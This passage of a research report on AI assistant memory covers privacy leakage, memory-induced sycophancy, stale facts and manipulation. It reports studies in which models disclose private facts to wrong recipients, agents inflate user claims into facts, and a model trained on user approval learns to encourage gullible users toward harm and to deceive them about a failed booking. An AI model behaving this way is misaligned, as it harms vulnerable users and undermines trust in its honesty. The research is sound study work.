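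Two further experiments show that the memories caused most of these failures. In the first, the researchers gave each question a random set of memories from a different sample. The range of sycophancy failure rates across models fell from 59–100 percent to 6–42 percent, and the range for leakage fell from 4–59.5 percent to 2–20 percent. In the second, they removed the memories from the sycophancy questions, and five models still failed about 30 percent of the time on average. Some of these remaining failures come from the models' ordinary agreeableness. Others may be errors by the judge, which could still see the stored belief and may have marked answers as sycophantic because they happened to match it.

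### Why these are not everyday rates

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for samples that make models fail, so the 53 percent failure rate does not mean that memory distorts half of an assistant's answers. Testing candidate samples on more models made the selection harsher, raising the average leakage rate of five models by 15 percentage points on a subset of samples. The results with random memories are probably closer to everyday use, but they also relied on questions that the search had selected.

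The scoring rule raises the rates too. If each model had answered only once, the median rate would have been 28 percent for leakage and 87 percent for sycophancy. The judge was also strict about leakage. A person who scored 52 of the same answers agreed with only 68 percent of the failures the judge had found, compared with 83 percent for sycophancy.

The comparison between models is more reliable. Failure rates changed little when the researchers reworded the questions, used system prompts in the style of Gemini or Claude instead of ChatGPT, or put the question at the end of a longer conversation. When six people compared answers from eight models, their ranking closely matched the judge's. A separate rerun of the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, published in the Inspect Evals collection, found leakage of 25 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 53 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 17.5 and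 59.5 percent in the original. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 is real.

### Instructions, searches and headings

Pulipaka and colleagues tried several remedies on five models. Telling the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced leakage and sycophancy but made them miss helpful memories more often. An automatically optimized instruction struck a better balance. It told models to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat a user's opinions as fact. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other three remained highly sycophantic.

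The researchers also tried sending the model only memories whose embeddings resembled the question's. With a strict threshold, average leakage fell from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent. But the models failed 97 percent of the control samples, up from 20 percent, because the search had removed nearly everything useful. When a second language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell to 31 percent and control failures rose only to 27 percent, but sycophancy hardly changed.

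*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving every memory in the prompt but sorting them under headings such as health, finance and family. When the software could add its own headings, leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, and the models used helpful memories slightly more often. Sycophancy stayed at about 95 percent. Headings can help a model recognize that a memory about school has little to do with a credit card. They don't help with a memory such as "believes cash is the only real security", because it belongs under finance even though it is a bad reason to leave a debt unpaid.

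### Telling the wrong person

When an assistant writes a letter or an email for a user, it can reveal something it remembers about them to the recipient. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. For example, telling a doctor about a medicine the user takes is normal, but telling a landlord usually isn't.

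The researchers created ten fictional people with an average of 147 stored facts each. They asked models to write messages on these people's behalf to recipients such as a bank's loan officer or an employer's benefits coordinator. GPT-5 decided in advance which facts each message needed and which it should leave out. It made these decisions in three roles, ranging from someone very protective of their privacy to someone unconcerned about it, and the test counted only the facts on which all three roles agreed. A typical message needed about seven facts and should have left out about 84.

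The main measure is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once where it should withhold them, across five attempts at every task. The second measure, completeness, is the average share of necessary facts that a message includes.

| Model | Facts wrongly revealed at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
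| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In one message, a model told a university's financial aid office about an increase in the user's blood pressure medication. In another, it gave an employer the case number of a divorce.

These percentages add up risk over many messages, and a single message is much safer. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40, with one attempt at each. Five attempts raised this to 25 percent. If a model reveals a fact with probability p each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

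1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If stored information independently distorts each draft with a probability of 5 percent, the chance that it distorts at least one of five drafts is 23 percent. A test with a single draft would understate the risk to a user who asks for several drafts of a letter and sends one without reading it closely.

The judge counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so the test missed hints. But the models were prompted to consider the memories when writing, which may have encouraged them to include too much. When asked for more discretion, the models made fewer wrongful disclosures but also left out necessary facts.

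The models often chose the right topic but shared too many facts about it. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82 percent of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14 percent of those it should not have had. Dividing memory by topic, which a later section examines, would not prevent this, because both kinds of fact belong to the same topic.

### Agreement with real users

PersistBench and CIMemories both use invented people, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 users and tested how that context changed models' answers. A memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement more than any other kind of context tested, by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

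In the same study, answers moved towards a user's viewpoint only when the model could work out that viewpoint from the context. A profile that does not reveal the user's politics therefore gives the model less to imitate. But some models became more agreeable even when the added text was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user, so removing personal data would not eliminate the problem.

### When a remark becomes a fact

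An assistant can also distort information when saving it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this with OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes-Agent, each running 16 different models. In every test, a simulated user made a doubtful claim in one chat. The researchers then erased the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim could reach the second chat only through notes the agent had chosen to write.

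In one case, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and described Sentimental Archiving, a method of cataloging every object. The agent noted that the user preferred this method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalog everything.

In tests by Mao and colleagues, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent of runs where it had not. The second figure is above zero because a model can reach the same view on its own. When the researchers compared runs of the same task, saving the claim still added 28 percentage points, which suggests that the gap does not arise only because agents chose to save more persuasive claims. These rates do not show how often this happens in everyday use, because half of the test items came from PersistBench.

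The agents often changed the claim as they wrote it down. In 39 percent of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a settled preference or a fact. In 25 percent, they left out that the claim came from the user. Later answers were most likely to agree with the claim when the agents had given it more authority. Outsiders can also plant false memories in an assistant, and these look like any other note.

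Newer models failed much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the average failure rate fell from 71 percent for GPT-5.5 to 15 percent for GPT-6 Sol. But the newer models still failed more often when a claim was saved. Across the four newest models that the researchers compared with their predecessors, 41 percent of runs with a saved claim failed, compared with 17 percent of runs without one. Progress has been less clear on PersistBench itself, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to the Gemini 3 Pro in the table above, failed 64 percent of a smaller set of leakage samples and 98 percent of the sycophancy ones.

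### Months of changes

Over longer periods, facts go out of date and notes are rewritten several times. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a test of how assistants handle outdated facts. It simulates ten people over a week, a month or three months. In the three-month version, each person has about 2,000 conversations and makes nearly 1,200 changes to what the assistant should know, 37 percent of which are updates or deletions. That is over 20 conversations a day, far more than most people have with an assistant.

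The questions check whether an answer uses current facts and avoids outdated ones. If a user has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films, for instance, the assistant should recommend something else. The score is

max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

where P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the proportion of the checks that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question has six current facts to include and two outdated ones to avoid, so λ is 0.25. An answer that includes all six but also uses both outdated facts scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A high score can therefore conceal a serious mistake, such as a recommendation that relies on an old allergy list.

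Uddin and colleagues tested four models and six memory systems and found that both often reused outdated facts. The memory systems did only slightly better than the models, although all six used the small GPT-4o mini to write their answers. *When Memory Spans Months*, a summary by Genies, the company where the research took place, mentions follow-up checks on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, so an outdated memory can cause legal problems as well as bad advice.

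Drift is harder to measure. Mao and colleagues examined notes after a single chat, and Uddin and colleagues tracked changes in the user's life, but neither team followed one summary through months of rewriting. Even rare errors could add up over that time. Suppose a system rewrites a profile every night from the previous night's version, and each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of distorting a particular statement. If nothing corrects the errors, the chance that the statement is distorted after 90 nights is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 percent. The 1 percent is hypothetical, and a good system might do much better. The calculation also applies only when each version builds on the last. A system that returns to the user's original words each time can correct an earlier mistake.

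### Which failures keeping less would cure

An assistant cannot misuse a fact it does not have. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant while giving GPT-5 more facts that its message should leave out. GPT-5's wrongful disclosures rose steadily, but its messages included no more of the necessary facts.

Other experiments changed how a model used its memories without changing the memories themselves. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model wrongly revealed about 26 percent of the facts in CIMemories after 48 tasks. After the model was trained to judge what each setting called for, the figure stayed below 5 percent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples to make it more helpful could lead it to share private memories in the wrong setting, such as disclosing an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

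Leakage therefore depends largely on how the assistant uses what it has stored. A user's peanut allergy doesn't belong in a letter to a landlord, but the assistant needs to know about it when suggesting recipes. Deleting it would stop the leak but cause a more dangerous failure. Storing less helps with facts that serve no stated purpose, such as the user's school maths results. For other facts, the company needs a better model or some control over which memories reach the prompt.

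The case for keeping less is stronger for sycophancy. Headings and a second model's selection hardly reduced it, and the strict search did so only by discarding almost everything useful. Few of the purposes set out earlier require a record of what a user believes about money, medicine or politics. A user who wants the assistant to consider her view can state it in the question. But some memories with a legitimate use carry the same risk. The largest group of sycophancy samples in PersistBench, 81 of the 200, concerned professional life, and one common failure was to defer to a user's claimed expertise. An assistant that helps a nurse with her work may need a record of her profession, but it should still correct her if she gets a dose wrong.

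Mao and colleagues tested both approaches to saved claims on one model, MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction against saving the claim reduced the failure rate from 35 to 29 percent, about the same as in runs that had saved nothing. In a separate comparison, telling the agent to treat every note as unverified reduced the failure rate from 36 to 28 percent when the later questions were in the same domain as the claim. The second method left the notes in place, so it improved the answers without reducing the amount of data the company held.

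Expiry dates would prevent many stale answers, as long as the assistant does not find the old fact again in a stored chat. Keeping less can make drift harder to correct, because a system can return to the user's original words only if the company has kept them. The company can save the one relevant sentence with its date rather than the whole chat, which would be excessive. For example, "I'd like some cash in hand while I change jobs" is hardly longer than the summary "prefers saving to paying off debt", and it shows that the preference was temporary.

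## Whether stored information makes manipulation easier

The bad answers about the credit card were accidents, but a company, an advertiser or an attacker could use what an assistant remembers to influence a user on purpose. A model can also learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. Experiments support only parts of the argument that storing less would reduce this danger.

### Three uses of one memory

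*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. Assistant memory needs a slightly wider definition of manipulation, because an assistant can exploit a user's grief without telling her anything false. Here, manipulation means influencing someone's decision by deceiving them, hiding the aim, or exploiting a weakness that makes them less able to weigh the reasons.

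Suppose an assistant remembers that a user's father died in May and that she has been researching his family. In September she asks whether to renew her genealogy subscription. Telling her that a cheaper plan includes the Irish parish records she needs would be ordinary personalization. Recommending renewal because no other site has those records would be open persuasion, since she can check that reason. Writing that her father deserves a finished family tree, without disclosing that the assistant's owner earns a commission on renewals, would be manipulation.

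All three replies use the same two memories, so a designer can't find the dangerous entries just by looking for entries that look sinister. Memory-induced sycophancy is a separate problem, because an assistant that merely agrees too readily isn't pursuing anyone's hidden aim.

### The argument for keeping less

The argument has four steps:

1. Memory reveals a user's traits and the moments when she is vulnerable.
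2. The system, or someone who controls it, can tailor messages to them.
3. Tailored messages influence people more than general ones.
4. Keeping less therefore reduces the risk.

The first step in the argument, that stored memories can reveal a user's psychology, is hard to dispute. Zannettou found psychological details among real ChatGPT memories, and researchers have inferred personal attributes from much less detailed data, such as Facebook likes and Reddit posts. A dated memory can also show when someone is having a bad month.

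The second step needs no new technology. The application already puts memories in the prompt, so whoever controls the application can add an instruction to exploit them. Researchers have tested the third step most, with mixed results. The fourth step depends on the unstated assumption that the manipulator could not get the same information from the current conversation.

### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known test of the third step is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which reports on 600 short online debates involving 900 people in the United States. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, which the participant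 had given in a survey.

When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people who did not have them. This means that when the model and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, the model was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. The same facts did not measurably help human opponents.

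That comparison changes two things, replacing a person with GPT-4 and adding the personal data. For assistant memory, the useful comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between these two, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) now reports that the data raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase. With 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to tell whether the six facts made GPT-4 much more persuasive or made no difference.

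The arguments GPT-4 wrote with personal data looked much like those it wrote without, on measures such as tone and pronoun use. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the model chose different issues to raise. If so, an auditor reading a single answer would have little chance of noticing that a profile had shaped it.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on the same debates, summarizes one experiment in which demographic and political data gave GPT-4 no significant advantage, and another in which advertisements rewritten to suit people's personalities were slightly more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people, in which messages ChatGPT had matched to a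 reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that microtargeting, or tailoring a message to an individual or small group, persuades people much more than a single generic message. Personality may be more useful to a persuader than age or party, but there are too few studies here to be sure.

### What a profile adds

The largest test found that personal information made models slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. In some conversations, the model's prompt included the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In others, the researchers had trained the model with that information plus nine demographic and political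 details.

On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalization added more than one point. By comparison, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the effect of personalization was roughly equal to that of one or two more claims.

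There is a simple reason why a profile might add so little. Let e(m, x) be how far message m moves person x. Someone who must send everybody the same message picks the one with the best average. Someone who knows each person perfectly picks the best message for each. The gain from tailoring is

G = E[maxₘ e(m, x)] − maxₘ E[e(m, x)]

where E is the average over all the people and maxₘ picks the most effective message. If the same message works best on everyone, G is zero however much the sender knows. Tailoring pays only when people respond differently.

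But a small average gain can hide a large effect on a few people. In a hypothetical case, one message moves everyone by 10 points, and another moves 2 percent of people by 30 points and the rest not at all. Sending the second message to that 2 percent and the first to everyone else raises the average by only 0.4 points, which is about the gain the 2025 study measured. Nothing in the study suggests that such a group existed, but its average does not rule one out. That possibility matters because the worry about manipulation is mostly about the few people who are easy to exploit.

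### Beating experts with facts

More recent models persuade people very well without this kind of help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

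The models seem to have the advantage because they say more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. False claims appeared to persuade participants about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

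None of this persuasion required a memory of the user. The researchers told the models to argue from information about the issue, and the persuaders and participants were strangers. AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so the models didn't have to know what kind of person they were talking to.

The experiments also reveal less about assistants because the messages came from strangers. The paper notes that messages can be unusually effective between people who already have a relationship, such as friends or a doctor and patient. Someone who has confided in an assistant for two years may trust it more than she would a canvasser. Memory could then help a manipulator by building trust, even if the stored details did little to improve the arguments, but the experiments did not test this.

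AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants questioned again five to ten months later. But an assistant talks to the same person repeatedly, so it could in theory keep renewing the effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026) tested roughly this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

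Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The covert chatbot could argue only when a user raised the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

This experiment comes closest to manipulation as defined above, since the chatbot hid its aim. The result is reassuring about politics, which many people seldom discuss with a chatbot, but less so about subjects that users raise every day, such as what to buy or whether to call an ex. The chatbot was also arguing against what people already thought, which is harder than manipulating them into something they are already tempted to do.

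The experiments differ in what the AI had to work with.

| Experiment | What the AI had about each person | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Six survey answers | GPT-4 and people, each with and without the answers |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A stated opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine more survey details | Models with and without personal data |
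| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No shared history; the models argued from facts about the issue | AI and human experts |
| Kalla, 2026 | The user's existing view on one policy | Covert argument, open argument and none |

Only the first two experiments in the table varied the amount of personal data, and both took that data from surveys. None compared an assistant that had months of a user's confidences with one that had none. The third step of the argument is therefore weak for demographic facts and largely untested for the information people worry about most.

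*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on a large scale outside experiments. If a general campaign were changing many votes, somebody should have noticed by now, but manipulation aimed at a few susceptible people would be much harder to spot.

### Models that learn whom to exploit

A model can pick out such people without being told to. Companies can train models on user approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied which behaviors this training rewards, using simulated users and mainly a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

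In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved of encouragement to go ahead. The prompt contained a short background on each user, which hinted that users in the second group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice. It also learned to do this when the background did not describe them as gullible, because other differences were enough to tell the groups apart.

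The background in these prompts is much like a stored memory. Without such a cue, a model has to treat both kinds of user alike, and encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98 percent. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about the paid workers who rate answers for AI companies. A model usually has no information about the worker, so it can learn only the tricks that work on people in general. The experiment is the best experimental support for storing less about users, although its users were simulated and a real user may supply the cue in her next message.

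Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In one setting, though, where the chatbot was supposed to book tickets but the booking tool had failed, filtering taught it to manipulate users more subtly. It talked them out of traveling instead of lying that the booking had succeeded. The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

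In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Companions and advertisements

Companies that run companion chatbots earn more when people keep talking, which gives them a reason to exploit users' attachment. Researchers led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School examined how six popular companion apps replied when a user said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at a secret the companion was about to share. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics increased activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly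 out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. One of the six apps, which is designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a company can choose to avoid them.

A companion can urge a user to stay without remembering anything about them, since it only needs to recognize the word "goodbye." Memory could let it replace a general appeal that might work on many people, such as "Don't go yet," with one aimed at a particular user, such as "you told me evenings are the worst since the divorce." These experiments don't show whether the personal appeal keeps people longer.

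In advertising, the main danger is concealment. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that chatbots can build detailed profiles from everyday conversations and use them to insert undisclosed, personalized advertisements into their answers. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. However, people are not very good at judging what influenced them, and such reports can't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of hiding the advertisement. A hidden advertisement would be manipulative even if the company had chosen it at random, because the user believes she is reading neutral advice.

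An advertisement can exploit a user's weakness even if a label keeps it from being deceptive. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's gambling debts might show her a clearly marked advertisement for a high-interest loan on the day her rent is due. The principle of purpose limitation governs whether a company may reuse memories for advertising at all.

### What the EU's ban covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.

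Both bans apply only when a system distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, though distorting behavior need not be the system's objective. The first ban also requires that the technique materially distort the person's behavior by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

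Invoking the user's dead father to get her to renew a £15 subscription is shabby but probably wouldn't count as significant harm, though pushing her to spend her savings might. According to the recitals, harm can accumulate over time, which matters for an assistant that applies slight pressure every day. They also state that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

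The second ban's list of vulnerabilities does not include grief or loneliness. A regulator acting against an AI companion for exploiting a lonely user would therefore probably have to use the first ban, unless the user's loneliness was connected to her age, a disability or her social situation.

Neither ban covers storage, so a company could keep a full psychological profile without breaching Article 5 as long as it didn't use the profile to manipulate. It would still have to justify the profile under the GDPR. To enforce the ban, an authority has to show the distorted decision and the likely harm, which is difficult when each user sees different answers and nothing in those answers reveals the profile. Under the data minimization rule, the authority only has to show that the company kept something it did not need.

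### Which memories carry the most risk

The most dangerous entries are probably notes on what influences a particular person, such as "buys when an offer is about to end" or "keeps talking if praised". A manipulator could act on these notes directly. No experiment has directly measured their effect, but training on user approval rewards a model for learning what influences each user, and hardly any ordinary task requires storing that information.

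Weaknesses and crises come next, such as an addiction, a recent bereavement, debts, or dependence on the assistant itself. These are close to the cues that the simulated therapy chatbot learned to exploit. Inferred psychological traits, such as "anxious" or "easily led", belong near them because Matz and colleagues found that messages were more effective when matched to personality. Even a wrong label can do harm, because a user mislabeled as gullible may be treated as gullible.

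Knowing a user's age, education and political affiliation appears to help a persuader only slightly. The persuasion experiments are therefore a poor argument for deleting a user's age, though a company may have other reasons not to store a user's politics.

Some of the riskiest information can also protect people. A user who is trying to stop gambling may want the assistant to remember this so that it never suggests a weekend in Las Vegas. Deleting that memory would keep it from a manipulator, but the assistant could no longer use it to help her. She could reasonably want to keep the memory if the company uses it only to leave gambling out of the assistant's suggestions.

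Storing less data doesn't prevent manipulation that needs no personal data, such as overwhelming someone with claims or lying about a booking. It also can't hide what a user reveals in the current conversation. In another setting built by Williams and colleagues, the model inferred users' politics from how they phrased a question and learned to agree with them, however extreme their views were. If a user writes at two in the morning that her partner has left and she can't pay the rent, the assistant has information a manipulator could exploit, but it needs most of that information to give her decent advice.

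What the company saves after that conversation still matters. If it saves nothing, the assistant has no record of that night when she asks about a loan in November. If it saves "partner left, worried about rent", the assistant can use that note in every later conversation, and anyone who buys the company or breaks into its database can read it.

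## Which kinds of information to keep, to ask about and to leave out

An assistant has only a moment to decide whether to save a note like "partner left, worried about rent", so its designer has to decide beforehand how it treats each kind of information. The best starting points are what ChatGPT has saved about real people and what people later wished an assistant would forget.

### What ChatGPT saved

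Zannettou's study used data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe or the United States, who obtained it from OpenAI through the GDPR's right of access and donated it for research. The 2,050 memories in the study came from 65 of these users. In conversations where ChatGPT saved any memories, it did so about once every eleven messages.

To find out which memories users had asked for, the researchers searched their messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". They found requests for only 84 memories, or 4 percent, and attributed the rest to ChatGPT. A keyword search misses requests such as "from now on, answer in French", and the phrases listed in the study are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. The true share may therefore be higher than 4 percent, but probably not by much. In *What does ChatGPT remember about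 you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of a request in 0.6 percent. He calls this analysis a first pass that may contain errors.

GPT-4o labeled 7 percent of the memories in Zannettou's study as special-category data, most often health data. These memories were concentrated in certain accounts. Each person had about 32 memories, so an even spread would have given roughly 90 percent of people at least one special-category memory, but only 54 percent had any.

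The study also reports that 28 percent of the entries contained personal data, but legally all 2,050 are personal data because OpenAI links them to accounts. GPT-4o labeled each entry based on its text alone, and the labels were rough. Two researchers who checked 100 English entries agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with GPT-4o 74 percent of the time.

GPT-4o found psychological content in 52 percent of the entries. Most of it was fairly ordinary, since nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a preference, a wish or a goal. About one in seven recorded an emotion, such as the user sometimes feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

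According to the study, 84 percent of the memories were grounded in what users had said. That figure measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, which included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so a mistake saved in March could make the same mistake look well grounded in June. When GPT-4o compared meaning instead of words, it classified 77 percent of memories as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, and 9 percent as having weak support or none. Some memories in the last group may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o was not given.

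Garimella found that about 65 percent of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. The rest included a database username with its password, an access token for a company's analytics, and lists of psychiatric drugs with doses. Such entries were rare, but a thief could break into a database with a single working password.

### What OpenAI said it would save

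OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which announced the feature in February 2024, said the company was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless a user explicitly asked. About 144 of the 2,050 memories contained special-category data, but the researchers detected only 84 requests to remember anything, sensitive or not. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, about 60 sensitive memories would have been saved without a detected request.

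OpenAI's help pages give different answers about whether ChatGPT will save sensitive information, such as a diagnosis. *Your year with ChatGPT* still says that ChatGPT is trained not to remember such details proactively. The main help page on memory no longer makes that promise and tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

The donated memories also predate the synthesized profiles that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested several assistants that June and July. They invented two people, wrote conversations in which these people mentioned 83 kinds of personal detail without asking the assistant to remember any, and checked what each assistant had kept. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared in the visible memory or if the assistant could repeat it later.

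In a test with two invented people who revealed everything about themselves, ChatGPT stored 81 percent of the details, Microsoft's Copilot 40 percent, Gemini 34 percent and Claude 31 percent. ChatGPT kept 91 percent of the health details. Claude kept no identifiers such as phone numbers, but it kept all the financial details, so an assistant that stores few details overall may still store sensitive ones. The test can't measure how much an assistant stores about a typical user. The result for Claude is also out of date, because Anthropic introduced a setting for sensitive topics in August.

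### Rewriting the question

In Zannettou's study, the researchers also built and tested a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less personal wording. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The second wording gives ChatGPT less reason to record that the user smokes.

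In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged at least 94 percent of the rewritten versions less revealing. The answers were still as useful in 87 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the model's setup. However, the researchers chose questions that had produced a memory when they first appeared, to avoid replaying a long conversation. A user who wants to know whether her symptoms suggest diabetes can't leave out the symptoms. For questions like that, the assistant has to use the information without saving it.

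### What people want forgotten

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 Americans about times they had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The researchers sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. The last column below compares these categories with the GDPR's list of special-category data.

| What people wanted forgotten | Examples | On the GDPR's list? |
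|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Phone number, home address | No |
| Health | Diagnosis, medication, therapy | Yes |
| Finances | Debt, income | No |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Lawsuit, immigration case | No |
| Work and career | Job search, poor performance | No |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Fertility, sexual activity | Yes |
| Romantic relationships | Breakup, cheating | In part |
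| Family and close relations | A sibling's private details | No |
| Conflict with other people | Dispute with a coworker or neighbor | No |
| Emotional vulnerability | Loneliness, shame, despair | In part |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent | No |
| Adverse life events | Abuse, bereavement, eviction | In part |
| Stigmatized activities | Drug use, adult-content work | In part |
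| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, experiences of racism | Yes |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, party preference | Yes |

Only four categories clearly match the GDPR's list of special-category data. Four more overlap with it, because a breakup can reveal someone's sexual orientation and an addiction is a health condition. The other seven are outside the list, although the EU Court's ruling on the Lithuanian declarations would protect any entry from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. A company that filtered out only special-category data could still save an entry such as "feels like a failure at work".

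People can feel differently about two facts in the same category, such as work. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in tech but not that she is looking for another job, because it could damage her standing if her employer found out. The GDPR doesn't treat either fact as special category data.

The survey can't show how common these wishes are, because Xu and colleagues recruited only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something. It also misses harms nobody has noticed yet. But the list is probably fairly complete for this group, since the last 50 people interviewed added no new category.

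Many of the people surveyed had good reasons for sharing personal information, such as getting legal guidance or relationship advice. Others said more than they intended because they were distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Telling people to be more careful would not help either group.

### Three levels

Anthropic's current policy for Claude sorts information into three levels. By default, Claude remembers a user's projects and working style, and the people and places in her life. It saves details about topics such as health, ethnicity, religion and politics only if she turns on a setting. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if she asks.

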